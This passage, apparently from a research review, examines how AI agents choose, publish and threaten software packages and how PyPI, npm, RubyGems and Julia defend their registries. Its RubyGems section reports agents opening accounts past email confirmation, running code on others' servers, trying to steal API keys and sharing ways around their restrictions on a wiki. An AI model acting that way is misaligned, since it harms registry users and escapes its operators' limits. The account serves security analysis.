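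*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison. It examined 117,062 dependency changes in pull requests by agents and people. These pull requests included the 33,596 by agents that Duma and colleagues studied. Of the package versions that agents added or updated to, 2.46% had a vulnerability that was already public, compared with 1.64% for people. For both groups, a fixed version was available in over 80% of these cases.

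People also removed more vulnerabilities. Their changes fixed 1,975 and introduced 659, while the agents' changes fixed 826 and introduced 924. This counts against Staltz, but Singla and colleagues acknowledge that the agents and the people may have been doing different work. The people's pull requests averaged nearly ten dependency changes each, and the agents' averaged fewer than two. Many of the people may have been updating all of a project's packages at once, often to get rid of known vulnerabilities.

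The comparison also covers only the safety of versions, while Staltz's claim is about packages. A good package should suit the task, have a maintainer who fixes bugs, and bring in few further dependencies. Sometimes the best choice is no package. For example, a programmer who needs to read dates in a single format can write a few lines of code instead of installing plaindates.

Singla and colleagues propose a benchmark that would measure some of this. An agent would receive a copy of a real project and a task, and the benchmark would check whether the code works, whether the agent used packages the project already had, and whether it avoided unnecessary or vulnerable ones. Some tasks would include rules about dependencies, and others would leave the choice to the agent. They plan to compare agents with each other and with simple rules, so testing Staltz's claim would require adding a human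 group.

A fair experiment could assign the same tasks at random to programmers working without AI, agents working alone, and programmers working with agents. All would start from the same project on the same date. Experienced maintainers would then rate the chosen packages without knowing who had chosen them, and two years later the researchers would check which had been abandoned or turned out to be unsafe.

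Such an experiment would need a large sample if it looked for rare failures. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 2.46% and 1.64%, it would need about 4,700 independent choices from each group. It would need far fewer if it compared ratings of how well a package suits its task, because every choice would provide useful information.

AI agents may well do better than people at choosing packages. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found passwords or similar secrets written into the code in 0.9% of agents' pull requests, compared with 2.2% of human ones. That finding is about code, not the choice of packages, but it shows that agents can be more careful than people in some respects.

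Even if AI made better choices on average, its mistakes could do more damage because they are so alike. Suppose 1,000 programmers each need a package for handling dates. If 30 choose badly but pick 30 different packages, an attack on one of those packages affects one programmer. If an assistant chooses badly for only 20 but recommends the same package each time, one attack affects all 20. The 104 shared names and the models' tendency to choose the same old versions suggest this concern is realistic.

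### From experiments to everyday use

The experiments measured what assistants do when they have to name or install a package, but not how often that happens. In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Twist and Zhang (2025) found that only 1.3% of 26,760 agent pull requests added a new dependency. The pull requests came from the collection that Singla and colleagues also used. The agents mostly worked with packages that a project already had.

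The true share may be much higher. Twist and Zhang counted 2,128 new dependencies, while the figures from Singla and colleagues imply that agents added about 24,000. Singla and colleagues included more programming languages and about 7,000 more pull requests, but that seems too little to explain an elevenfold difference. Twist and Zhang found additions in only nine of 7,480 JavaScript and TypeScript pull requests, which is surprisingly few, since programmers in those languages use many small packages.

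Both studies also cover established projects with at least 100 stars on GitHub. An agent that writes a new package has to choose all of its dependencies. Twist and Zhang found that much of the variety in their data came from a few pull requests that created whole projects. Nobody appears to have measured how agents choose dependencies for the thousands of new packages that reach PyPI and npm each week.

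The rate of invented names does not measure how often people install malware because of one. Across Churilov's five models, about 2,700 of every 100,000 answers contained an invented name. If all invented names were equally common, about 30 of those answers would name a package that somebody registered within six months, and about one would name the package known to have contained malware. The number of malware installations could be higher than that because attackers would choose the names that models invent most often. It could also be lower because some users never run the code, and an agent that sees an installation fail may look for a real package instead.

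## Incidents of automated and malicious publishing

AI agents can publish packages as well as install them. In May 2026, OpenAI's AI agents uploaded so many packages to RubyGems, the Ruby package registry, that it stopped accepting new accounts for four days. Outside researchers did not trace the uploads to OpenAI until September.

### The flood on RubyGems

The most detailed account is *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026). It is based on the packages, which were public, and on conversations with the people who run the registry. It dates the first package from an OpenAI agent to 5 May. The first one with "oai" in its name appeared on 8 May, and the agents submitted over 2,000 packages on 11 and 12 May.

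Software from Mend, a company that helps to protect RubyGems, flagged more than 120 new malicious packages on 11 May, the first day of the flood, according to Mend's report *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack*. RubyGems closed registration the next day. In status notices that IsDown (2026) reproduces, it blamed a "DDoS attack", an attempt to overwhelm a service with traffic. Early on 13 May RubyGems announced that the uploads had stopped, and that it had blocked the accounts and removed more than 500 packages. It reopened registration on 16 May. People who already had accounts could install and publish packages throughout, as Adlam points out in *RubyGems May Attack*.

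The agents published five more packages on 26 and 27 May and another 83 within three hours on 18 June, according to *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026).

These packages were no use to Ruby programmers. The agents used them, and a separate website that builds documentation for Ruby packages, to fetch web pages, then published what they collected as further packages. In May they mostly sought meeting calendars and agendas from three London councils (Lambeth, Southwark and Wandsworth). In June they tried to reach a dataset on counties from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They also tried to obtain other users' API keys, the credentials that let a program publish on behalf of an account.

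Published package counts vary widely. Kitts and colleagues counted over 2,000 submissions in two days, while RubyGems reported removing more than 500 packages by 13 May and may have removed others later. Mend wrote of "tens of thousands" of packages from thousands of accounts, perhaps because it included uploads that never became public. Kitts and colleagues' figure is the easiest to trust because they counted packages that other people could look up, whereas Mend was describing the success of its own product.

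### The search for a human motive

In May, most observers assumed that a person was behind the flood. Maciej Mensfeld of Mend called it a "major malicious attack" aimed mostly at the registry's own team (The Hacker News, 2026). SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations* blamed "threat actors" and also described RubyGems, not its users, as the target. Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* described the flood in its title as an attack on staff.

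Socket, the package-scanning company that employs Staltz, studied more than 150 of the packages and had trouble finding a motive. The council pages were already public on the councils' websites, so stealing them made no sense. Socket suggested spam, a trial version of a self-spreading program, a deliberate test of how registries can be abused, or an automated scraper using RubyGems for storage. The last suggestion was close to the truth, but Socket also stressed that the mechanics were intentional, with repeated uploads, rising version numbers and built-in credentials.

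An agent working through a task also acts deliberately, so signs of planning could not show that a person had done it. The motive would make sense if the agents had been told to look up facts and had no ordinary way to reach the web. An agent without normal internet access might try anything that would fetch the agenda of a Southwark committee, which a person could find by opening the council's website.

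### The evidence that the agents were OpenAI's

Kitts and colleagues first argue that an AI wrote the packages. They ran some through Pangram's text detector, which rated them 100% AI-generated. They acknowledge that this result cannot identify the company. It is also weak evidence that agents were acting on their own, since a person could have asked a chatbot for the code and then run it. Pangram also warns that its detector makes more mistakes on templated text, which mass-produced packages tend to contain.

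Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their names, 15 listed "oai" as the author, and one gave a contact address beginning with "openai". But publishers can type anything into these fields, so someone could have been impersonating OpenAI. A customer using one of OpenAI's models might also have chosen such names.

Impersonation seems unlikely, because nobody tried to benefit from it. Someone who wanted to embarrass OpenAI would presumably have pointed out the names in May, but the names attracted no public attention for four months. Many of them look like labels for experiments, with "test", "proxy" or "fetch" next to the "oai". One of these packages also appears outside the researchers' report. OSV's *MAL-2026-8210* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities and malware, listed it as malicious on 7 July.

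The best evidence came from Kitts and colleagues, who found that the agents on RubyGems in June had accessed 49 of the same files as AI agents discovered earlier on a little-known German wiki. *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that those earlier agents had taken over the wiki in May and used it as a message board, where they pooled answers to timed web-lookup tasks and shared ways around their restrictions. OpenAI had confirmed that the wiki agents were its own.

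A copycat is unlikely to have arranged that, because the report on the wiki did not come out until September. Another company's agents may have been working on the same set of questions and needed the same files, but the "oai" in the names makes that less likely.

The link to the May flood is weaker. The agents on RubyGems in May were looking for different files of a similar kind. Of the packages, 1,397, at most two thirds of the total, mentioned a web-reading service that the wiki agents had used heavily. Many also mentioned example.com, an address the wiki agents had used to test whether they could post. Many programmers use the same service, and example.com is meant for use in examples, so neither mention would be strong evidence alone. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, a blog post named after the report, Willison (2026) also found the similarity to the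 wiki agents more convincing than the names or the writing style.

OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had been involved. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* (Muncaster, 2026), the company described their work as "benign tasks" and said they had used RubyGems to get online and look up public information. A company has little reason to admit this falsely, so the admission is stronger evidence than any of the clues in the packages. In the quoted statement, OpenAI does not give a number of packages or mention the attempts to obtain keys.

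According to Adlam, RubyGems said it could not determine from its own evidence who was responsible. This doesn't contradict OpenAI, because a registry can see accounts, uploads and network addresses, but not which company's agent is using an account. Kitts and colleagues also had no access to the agents' recorded reasoning, so they could not say why the agents chose a package registry.

The word "benign" fits the agents' tasks, such as looking up a council agenda, but not their methods. The agents bypassed the registry's email confirmation to open many accounts, ran code on someone else's servers, and kept new users off RubyGems for four days.

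Kitts and colleagues understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told them it was responsible. Willison concludes that OpenAI either failed to find the incident in its records, even after similar incidents had come to light, or knew about it and chose not to tell RubyGems. OpenAI might also have found it but not yet told anyone. In a statement about the wiki, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it was still notifying parties that its models had affected in less significant ways. It also admitted that its disclosure practices "need to expand".

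### Whether the agents stole any credentials

On 12 May, the agents tried to exploit a then-unreported fault in the RubyGems server that could give one user's API key to someone else. Luke Marshall of Truffle Security independently reported the fault on 6 July, and RubyGems fixed it on 9 July, 58 days after the attempt.

RubyGems' *Security advisory* (2026) states that the team checked its access logs and found no sign that anyone had misused a key. The advisory came out in July, before anyone had publicly linked the May flood to OpenAI, and it does not mention the flood. According to Adlam, RubyGems reported in September that it had found no evidence that the attempts to obtain keys had succeeded.

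That is only partly reassuring, because the fault had probably existed for most of nine years and the logs that RubyGems checked in July covered only a small part of that time. RubyGems also records anything done with a stolen key under the owner's name, so only the network address and the software used could reveal a thief. RubyGems therefore did not rely on the logs. It cancelled every key of the affected type and asked owners to look for releases they had not published.

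Aaron Patterson, a core developer of Ruby, read the agents' code and found that if it failed to obtain someone's key, it used one already stored in the package. A successful upload therefore doesn't show whether the agents had stolen a key. With a stolen key, they could have published a new release of someone else's package, but they could not have altered existing releases.

### A wallet thief with a tidy README

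The question of AI authorship had come up on npm a year earlier, in a much smaller case. On 28 July 2025, an account called Kodane published @kodane/patch-manager, which was presented as a tool for checking licences and speeding up work with the registry but was designed to empty cryptocurrency wallets. It had over 1,500 downloads before npm removed it, though some probably came from machines that copy every new package.

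Safety, the security company that discovered the package, thought that Anthropic's Claude had probably written it. The code contained emojis, many status messages and clear, descriptive comments. The README was formatted much like those Claude writes, and changes were described in the comments as "enhanced", a word Claude often used.

The package's behavior is well established, because anyone with a copy could read the code. AI authorship is inferred from style, which is plausible because thieves seldom write careful comments for other people to read. The signs are not independent, since a programmer who had learned from AI-written examples might pick up the emojis, the comments and the README format together. Judging how much they prove would require knowing how often they occur in packages that people wrote without AI. Naming Claude requires a further inference, because other models write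 in similar ways. Even if Claude wrote every line, a person probably chose the target and published the package, so this case is very different from the one on RubyGems.

The package's README described a useful tool, but the source code openly described it as an "enhanced stealth wallet drainer". The thief either never read the code closely or did not expect anyone else to. Anyone who read only the documentation would have missed the warning in the code.

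### About 800 packages in 48 hours

In August 2026, a campaign published about 800 packages on npm in 48 hours. If new packages were still appearing at the rate Staltz measured in May, that would be roughly an eighth of all new packages on npm in those two days.

Such a pace suggests automation but not necessarily AI, since an ordinary script can upload the same file under hundreds of names. A pattern in the names would not settle the question either, because a few lines of code can join words from a list into names that sound like real tools. Better evidence would be 800 packages that each contained different working code and a different, sensible README, which a simple script could not write. Even then, a person might have run the campaign and used AI only to write the material. In the RubyGems case, only an admission from the agents' owner settled who had been acting.

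### When polish and accounts cost almost nothing

A polished README used to be some evidence of good faith because it took work to write. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 new packages are malicious. Before AI, 80% of the honest packages and 10% of the malicious ones might have had a polished README. A user who installed only polished packages would choose from 7,920 honest ones and 10 malicious ones, a risk of about 1 in 800. If AI raises both shares to 95%, the user chooses from 9,405 honest packages and 95 malicious ones, and the risk rises to 1 in 100, the same as if the user had ignored the README.

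These numbers are invented, but the result does not depend on them. Once honest and dishonest publishers are equally likely to have good documentation, users can no longer use it to tell them apart. It may even mislead users who still trust a tidy README as much as they did in 2020. They can still read it to learn what a package is supposed to do.

The time AI saves matters most to people who publish in bulk. If a convincing README takes two hours to write, 800 of them take 1,600 hours, or 40 weeks of full-time work. A spammer without AI would have copied one README 800 times, and a registry could have found the copies by comparing files. An AI assistant can word each README differently and write plausible examples, tests and a change history for each package. Package names that assistants invent and recommend would be obvious choices for these packages.

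Some signs of trust are still hard to fake. To make plaindates, the invented date package, look five years old, an attacker has to wait five years or take over an old package. Other well-known packages will depend on it only if their maintainers decide to use it. Download counts are less reliable because machines can inflate them. Careful users therefore have reason to give more weight to a package's age and to who else depends on it, although this puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage because their packages have neither age nor dependents.

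Blocking an account does little to stop an agent that can open another whenever it loses one. Each new account has a clean record, so the registry can't use past behaviour to judge it. RubyGems eventually blocked the accounts it found, but it also had to stop all new sign-ups. PyPI's terms require a human to open each account, which would prohibit what the agents did, but a registry can enforce such a rule only if it can tell who is signing up.

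The agents on RubyGems flooded the registry with unpolished packages, giving them names such as "oaibx0092307" that nobody looking for a useful library would install. This took up the staff's time but did little to deceive users. By contrast, @kodane/patch-manager was a single package from one account that relied on looking respectable. Neither attack needed both volume and a respectable appearance, but a future one could easily combine them.

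### How common such incidents are

These cases are very little help in estimating how often AI agents or AI-assisted criminals publish packages, because registries routinely remove malicious packages without announcing it. RubyGems' *Update on Malicious Gems Removal* (2025) describes removing suspicious packages as routine and adds that the team doesn't publicise every action. RubyGems' own systems detected 70–80% of the packages it removed. That percentage leaves out malicious packages that nobody has found, so it cannot be used to estimate the total.

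The cases that become public are also unusual, because security companies write about incidents that are large, strange or good publicity for their products. They can report AI authorship only if the publisher has left signs of it. If criminals used AI to write 100 malicious packages and removed the emojis and telltale comments from 90 of them, investigators would identify only the ten that were carelessly prepared as AI-written. Investigators may also mistake a person's work for AI's, which would raise the count.

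The RubyGems flood might still be recorded as unexplained spam if "oai" had not appeared in so many names. Willison asks how many similar incidents remain undiscovered. Researchers could start by searching old spam campaigns for the files and web services that the OpenAI agents used, but this would miss agents that had different tasks or came from other companies.

### Whether a reviewer would have stopped them

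The cases also don't show whether human review would have prevented the harm, since none of these packages had to pass a reviewer before publication. At five minutes each, 2,000 packages would take one person 167 hours, or about 21 working days, to review. But a reviewer would not need five minutes to reject a package with a random name and no purpose. Willison noticed that one of the agents had even left a comment in its code that began "malicious crawler/exfil for Southwark Jan 2026 docs".

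If RubyGems had held every package until a person approved it, the agents probably could not have used public packages to store their results. But they might have filled the review queue and made honest publishers wait. Even with package review, RubyGems would have needed someone to examine the server itself, as Marshall did, to repair a fault that had gone unnoticed for years.

A reviewer would almost certainly have refused @kodane/patch-manager after opening its source, but would probably have let it through after checking only the name, licence and README.

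## What PyPI and npm check automatically

Most checks on PyPI and npm are automatic. They mainly cover who published a release, which process built it and whether it contains malware. A few people handle the doubtful cases.

### Two-factor login

Since the beginning of 2024, PyPI has required a second login factor from everyone who publishes, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). An attacker who steals a password can therefore no longer publish with it alone.

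Login codes from a phone give only limited protection. In July 2025, attackers put a working copy of PyPI's login page at pypj.org, and four maintainers signed in there. Hopper explains that the fake page passed each code to the real PyPI within a fraction of a second. The attackers then published two malicious releases of the package num2words. A hardware key would have stopped the attackers because it works only with the genuine web address. PyPI reports that more than 52% of active users had a second factor that resists phishing by the end of 2025.

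On npm, two-factor protection has been the default for new packages since December 2025, but older packages kept their existing settings, according to GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025). Maintainers can create tokens (long passwords for automated jobs) that skip the second factor. These tokens can no longer change an account's security settings, and GitHub plans to stop them from publishing directly in January 2027, according to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026). If someone changes the email address of a high-impact npm account or uses a recovery code, GitHub makes the account read-only for 72 hours to give the real owner time to react to a theft.

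Two-factor authentication is good evidence that the account's owner allowed a release, but it does not protect against an owner who deliberately publishes malware or publishes code without reading it.

### Trusted publishing

Many maintainers publish releases through a build service such as GitHub Actions. This used to require a stored token, and anyone who copied it could publish too. Trusted publishing removes the need to store one. The publisher of plaindates tells PyPI once which repository and workflow (a file of build instructions) may publish it. At each release, the build service sends PyPI a signed statement of which workflow is running. If the details match, PyPI issues a token that soon expires.

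The share of new PyPI files uploaded through trusted publishing rose from about 10% to about 30% in a year, according to a talk by Mike Fiedler, PyPI's safety and security engineer, reported in bernat.tech's *PyCon US 2026 Packaging Summit Recap*. Trusted publishing also helps outsiders spot stolen credentials. GitHub notes that if a package that normally uses it suddenly stops, people investigate whether an attacker has published with stolen credentials.

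The method depends on the registry identifying the right repository. Until 2 October 2026, npm recognised a package's trusted repository by its name instead of its permanent ID, so someone who took over an abandoned name could presumably have published the package. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that Bloom Security, which sells protection against such attacks, found more than 1,500 exposed packages. GitHub fixed the flaw almost four months after Bloom reported it.

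When it works, trusted publishing proves that a release came from the build process the maintainer chose. That process publishes whatever is in the repository, including code that an AI agent added and nobody has read.

### Provenance attestations and the TanStack attack

A provenance attestation is a signed record of a package's origin. An impostor who uploads a fake copy of the plaindates package cannot produce an attestation that names the real repository. In 2025, 17% of uploads to PyPI included an attestation.

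Attackers can still obtain valid attestations by taking over the build process itself. On 11 May 2026, they published 84 malicious releases of 42 npm packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, all with valid provenance. SLSA (2026), a project that defines security levels for software builds, describes how they did it:

1. The attackers proposed a change to TanStack's code. A badly configured workflow ran the proposed code with the project's own privileges.
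2. That code planted malicious files in a cache, a store of files that later builds reuse.
3. TanStack's release workflow loaded the planted files. They copied its temporary identity token from the computer's memory and used it to publish.

The attestations correctly named TanStack's repository, workflow and main branch, so users who checked them would have found nothing wrong. The token's short life did not stop the attackers, because they used it immediately. The malware then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from other organisations.

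npm's provenance meets the second of SLSA's build levels, which requires a hosted build service that signs the record. The third level also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep signing credentials out of their reach. SLSA argues that this would have blocked the attack. It also points out that both workflow runs ended in failure, so an alert for releases from failed runs could have exposed the attack within minutes. But isolation only guarantees that the service built the code faithfully, and faulty or malicious source code will produce a faulty or malicious package.

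In June, GitHub restricted the ability of less trusted workflows to change shared caches. In August, another compromised npm release with valid provenance stole cloud credentials and republished itself on npm, RubyGems and PyPI, according to Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm*.

### Malware scanning on npm

In April 2026, GitHub wrote that npm received over 30,000 packages a day, that it scanned every version, and that hundreds of new packages a day contained malicious code. At that time, users could install a package before its scan finished, and a person confirmed each detection before GitHub acted.

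npm now scans packages before anyone can install them, a change announced in July in GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026). The scan typically takes about five minutes, but can take 15 or more. npm then publishes the package, holds it for manual review or blocks it, and publishers may be able to appeal a block. The registry therefore has people review packages, but only those that the scanner flags as suspicious.

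False alarms could overwhelm the reviewers. Suppose 300 of 30,000 daily packages are malicious, and the scanner catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag 270 malicious packages and 297 harmless ones. At five minutes each, checking all 567 would take about 47 hours of work a day, enough to occupy six people full-time. Vibe-coded packages add to the false alarms when they use functions like eval for no good reason.

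OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* criticises GitHub for announcing the change without giving a catch rate or a false-alarm rate. GitHub's announcement also does not say whether a person confirms each block. The article argues that GitHub must have automated this decision, because people cannot check hundreds of suspicious packages within five minutes. That does not quite follow, since five minutes is the typical delay for all packages, and those held for manual review may wait much longer.

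OpenSourceMalware also cites campaigns that the scanner failed to stop. The IndonesianFoods flood is weak evidence about the current scanner because it happened in 2025, before GitHub said that it scanned every version. The TanStack attack is better evidence because it came a month after that statement. OpenSourceMalware expects the scanner to catch known patterns but miss code that activates only at a certain time or place. Malicious publishers can persist on npm. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes a campaign of eight packages that began in August 2023.

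Some packages that aren't malicious, such as security testing tools, contain code that resembles malware. npm now requires their maintainers to declare this, keep the declaration in later versions, and include a file that explains the code's legitimate use. OpenSourceMalware objects that no attacker will ever comply, so the requirement only burdens honest publishers.

### Reports and quarantine on PyPI

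PyPI relies heavily on outsiders to find malware. Security researchers scan new packages and report suspicious ones through a special channel, and since 2024 any user has been able to report a package through a button on the site. PyPI's administrators can then quarantine the package, which stops installations without deleting it. Enough reports from trusted reporters can also trigger quarantine automatically.

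In March 2026, attackers published versions of two popular packages, LiteLLM and Telnyx, that stole users' credentials. They had obtained the packages' publishing tokens through Trivy, a security scanner that both projects used.

| Stage | LiteLLM | Telnyx |
|---|---|---|
| Upload to first report | 1 hour 19 minutes | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| First report to quarantine | 1 hour 12 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes |
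| Total exposure | 2 hours 32 minutes | 3 hours 42 minutes |

Users downloaded the malicious LiteLLM versions over 119,000 times in those two and a half hours. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations at the time fetched the latest version automatically. PyPI quarantined Telnyx automatically, but this took longer than it did for LiteLLM, perhaps because fewer people were using Telnyx and reporting problems.

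In 2025, PyPI's small team dealt with 66% of malware reports within four hours and 92% within 24 hours. The slowest took four days. These figures exclude the time before anyone reports the malware, which was more than half of the exposure time for LiteLLM. They also predate the surge in new packages.

Quarantine works only if somebody notices and reports a problem. Users of LiteLLM sent 13 reports, but a new package with three users may get none. Malware reports also wouldn't help with the date error in plaindates, which is an ordinary bug for its maintainer to fix.

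### Staff, funding and workload

According to the figures Fiedler presented, PyPI was getting around 24,000 new packages a month by April 2026, 3.1 times as many as in December 2024. Malware reports grew 2.5-fold over the same period. The number of active uploaders grew only 1.6-fold, so each was creating about twice as many packages on average as before.

Fiedler is still the only full-time safety engineer, and some support requests now wait longer. Larson (2026), in *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)*, counts more than 2,800 malware reports since the previous year's conference, or nearly eight a day. If each took half an hour, they would fill about half of one person's eight-hour day, seven days a week.

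Outside donors pay for much of this work. Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that funds open-source security, supports Fiedler and Seth Larson, who works on the security of Python more broadly. Amazon Web Services and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, first made Fiedler's position possible, according to PyPI's *Safety & Security Engineer* (2024). PyPI reports that Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency funded a recent audit of PyPI's software. In its announcements about npm, GitHub does not say how many people review suspicious packages or how fast they respond.

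### Limits on uploads

PyPI used to let an uploader create 40 new packages an hour and now allows four a day. One account could have created 2,000 packages in 50 hours under the old limit and would now need 500 days. But someone with 500 accounts could still create that many in a day. RubyGems had to halt all new registrations in May because OpenAI's agents kept opening accounts. PyPI also rejects disposable email addresses, which it says makes it harder to open many accounts.

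The limit also restrains honest people, but only slightly, since a programmer with an AI assistant could still publish 1,460 packages a year. It applies only to new packages, so it would not have prevented hundreds of releases of esdd-client in a day.

PyPI also protects old releases by no longer letting maintainers add files to them years after the first upload. A release can contain several files for different machines and versions of Python. Before this limit, an attacker with a stolen token could have added a malicious file to plaindates 0.1.0. Pip would then have chosen that file for any user whose machine it suited best, even if the user had deliberately stayed on the old version.

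PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to its announcement *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026). PyPI knew of no attack that had added files to an old release, but the LiteLLM and Telnyx attacks had revived a discussion that began in 2024.

The main objection to the 14-day limit was that some projects add files to old releases when a new version of Python comes out. PyPI found that only 56 of its 15,000 most popular packages had done this for Python 3.14 after the limit. *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?* gives a wider count of 1,295 projects that had added files of any kind that late to releases from 2025 onwards. These projects can publish a new version instead.

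The rule also means administrators no longer have to deal with old releases that contain both clean and poisoned files. It does not stop anyone from publishing a malicious or careless plaindates 0.1.1.

### Approval before release

npm now offers a step in which a person must approve a release, but maintainers choose whether to use it. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) announced the feature in May. An automated job sends the new version to a queue, where a maintainer can inspect or download it. Nobody else can install it until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. Maintainers who use trusted publishing can restrict their workflow to this route, so that a hijacked build cannot release anything without approval. That restriction would have held up the malicious TanStack releases.

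GitHub describes the approval as "proof of presence". It shows that someone with the right credentials was there, but not that they read the code. npm's *Staged publishing* tells maintainers to review a package before they approve it, but npm does not check whether they opened any files. Maintainers whose accounts have the newer batch feature can approve up to 100 packages with one confirmation and one login check. Maintainers can also approve packages they submitted themselves, so a solo maintainer can publish without anyone else's approval.

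Under GitHub's plan, from January 2027 tokens that bypass two-factor authentication can be used to submit packages only to this queue. Maintainers will still be able to publish directly through trusted publishing, so not every release will need approval.

PyPI has no approval queue of its own. Maintainers who publish through GitHub can set their workflow to wait until someone approves it there, and PyPI recommends this. *PEP 694* (Warsaw, Stufft and Durbin, 2022) proposes a way to upload a release privately, test it and then publish it. The proposal was still a draft when its supporters last posted it for discussion in July 2026. It would give maintainers a better chance to review a release but wouldn't require them to.

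### Delays before installation

Users can protect themselves from many attacks by waiting to install new releases. PyPI recommends a dependency cooldown, a setting that makes an installer ignore releases younger than, for example, three days. This would have protected users from the malicious versions of LiteLLM and Telnyx, both quarantined within four hours. A cooldown can also delay urgent security fixes, so Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies, applies its three-day wait only to ordinary updates.

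In October 2026, GitHub introduced a firewall that can block npm downloads based on a package's age, known malware or vulnerabilities, attestations and install scripts, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Launches npm Firewall to Block Malicious Packages Before Installation* (2026). Companies have good reason to want such filters, because few employees would inspect as many packages as AI agents install. Bloom Security estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical computer in a large company, and up to about 350 on a developer's machine.

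Three days without a reported problem is weak evidence that a package is sound if nobody has used it. It is much better evidence against malware, which researchers search for, than against ordinary bugs.

### A vibe-coded package that passes every check

Suppose the publisher of plaindates asks an AI agent for a JavaScript version and puts it on npm without reading the code. Like the original, the JavaScript version has a date error and an unused dependency.

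Suppose a maintainer logs in with a hardware key, so nobody has stolen her account. An AI agent puts the code in her GitHub repository, and her workflow builds it and sends it to npm through trusted publishing. The attestation correctly names the repository and workflow. The package contains no malware, so npm's scanner finds none. When the approval request arrives, she clicks "Approve" and touches her key. Three days later, a user's cooldown on new releases ends, and a firewall lets the package through because it has valid provenance and nobody has reported it.

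Every check worked as designed, and the package still gives wrong dates. The registry's records would look the same if she had spent a weekend reading the code and missed the error.

She has not broken any rule about AI either, since neither PyPI nor npm appears to have one for AI-written packages. npm's rule on code that resembles malware requires disclosure from publishers, but it concerns what the code can do, not who wrote it. A similar rule for AI would depend on publishers' honesty, and it would not distinguish her package from an AI-written one whose publisher had checked every line.

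### Whether scanning is the only workable defence

Staltz argues that nobody can manually review every new dependency, and that the faster AI lets developers work, the less worthwhile it is for them to stop and inspect one. He therefore recommends automated scanning of packages for signs of risky behavior, which is what his employer, Socket, sells.

Staltz is right about the volume. Spending ten minutes on each of npm's 30,000 daily packages would take 625 people working eight hours a day, and ten minutes is too short to understand most packages. But that doesn't make scanning the only viable defence. Cooldowns, approval steps and upload limits also reduce harm, and people could still read the small number of packages that most others depend on. The figures support Staltz's more modest claim, that manual review cannot remain the primary defence, much better.

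Malware scanners also look for malicious code and don't assess whether code was written carefully or competently. The password thief in the malicious version of plaindates has to send data to a stranger's server, which a scanner can detect, but the date error does nothing suspicious. Many of the faults that Deng and colleagues found in vibe-coded applications were missing protections, which malware scanners aren't designed to flag.

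Malware scanners have this limit, but other automated tools look for bugs and security weaknesses, and a current AI model could well find the date error if asked to test day-first dates. PyPI and npm do not require such tests. An automated tester would also need a reliable description of what the publisher wanted, and a README written by the same agent may not be reliable.

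## Registries and projects that require human review

Neither PyPI nor npm requires publishers to read their code before release. Some other registries and many open-source projects ask for human review, and their contributors started using AI tools at the same time as publishers on PyPI and npm. Their experience gives some idea of what problems reviewers catch and how much work review takes.

Comparing registries with and without human review is not a controlled experiment, because nobody assigned packages to them at random. Julia and R, the two languages whose registries use human checks, are popular with scientists and statisticians, while people use Python and JavaScript for almost every purpose. Authors who expect a refusal may never submit, and those who are refused can publish elsewhere. For example, a Julia programmer can install an unregistered package from its web address. If a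 reviewed registry holds better packages, that may be because of its reviewers, because of its authors, or because the worst packages went elsewhere.

### Julia's three-day wait

To add a package to Julia's General registry, an author has a bot open a pull request on the registry's GitHub repository. Software checks, among other things, that the package installs and loads. If the package passes, another bot merges the request after three days for a new package, or 15 minutes for a new version of an existing one. A person decides whether to merge requests that fail the checks.

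Anyone can comment during the three days, and a comment stops the automatic merge unless its author adds the tag "noblock". A single outsider can therefore force a discussion before the package is registered. On PyPI, outsiders can only report a package after it is published.

Nobody is required to review new packages, and the registry's README includes a warning that its packages "are not reviewed/scrutinized". A few volunteers glance at most new packages. The most active of them, Goerz, usually spends less than ten seconds checking that a package has some documentation and a reasonable name. A package like plaindates would easily pass this check despite its wrong dates.

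### The October 2025 debate

Vibe-coded packages made that glance much less useful, as Goerz explained in *Should General have a guideline or rule preventing registration of vibe-coded packages?* (2025), a discussion on Julia's forum. These packages look fine at first, but parts of them make no sense on a closer reading. Goerz then has to work out whether the package is nonsense or the author knows something he doesn't, which takes time and leads to awkward conversations.

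The opening post warned that there may be nobody who understands a vibe-coded package, that its bugs can be harder to spot than a novice's, and that people can produce these packages very quickly. It also listed problems with a rule: vibe-coding is hard to define, somebody has to check for it by hand, and authors would learn to hide the signs without understanding their code any better.

Opponents wanted a rule about quality alone. One argued that if a package is documented, well tested and useful, it should not matter how the author produced it. Amateurish linear algebra routines also suggest a bad package, and Julia has no special rule against those. If the problem is how fast people can now produce bad packages, the registry could limit how many each person registers.

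The same participant recalled that people once checked every line of every small update in Julia's registry. This stopped as Julia grew, before AI assistants existed, because there weren't enough people to do it.

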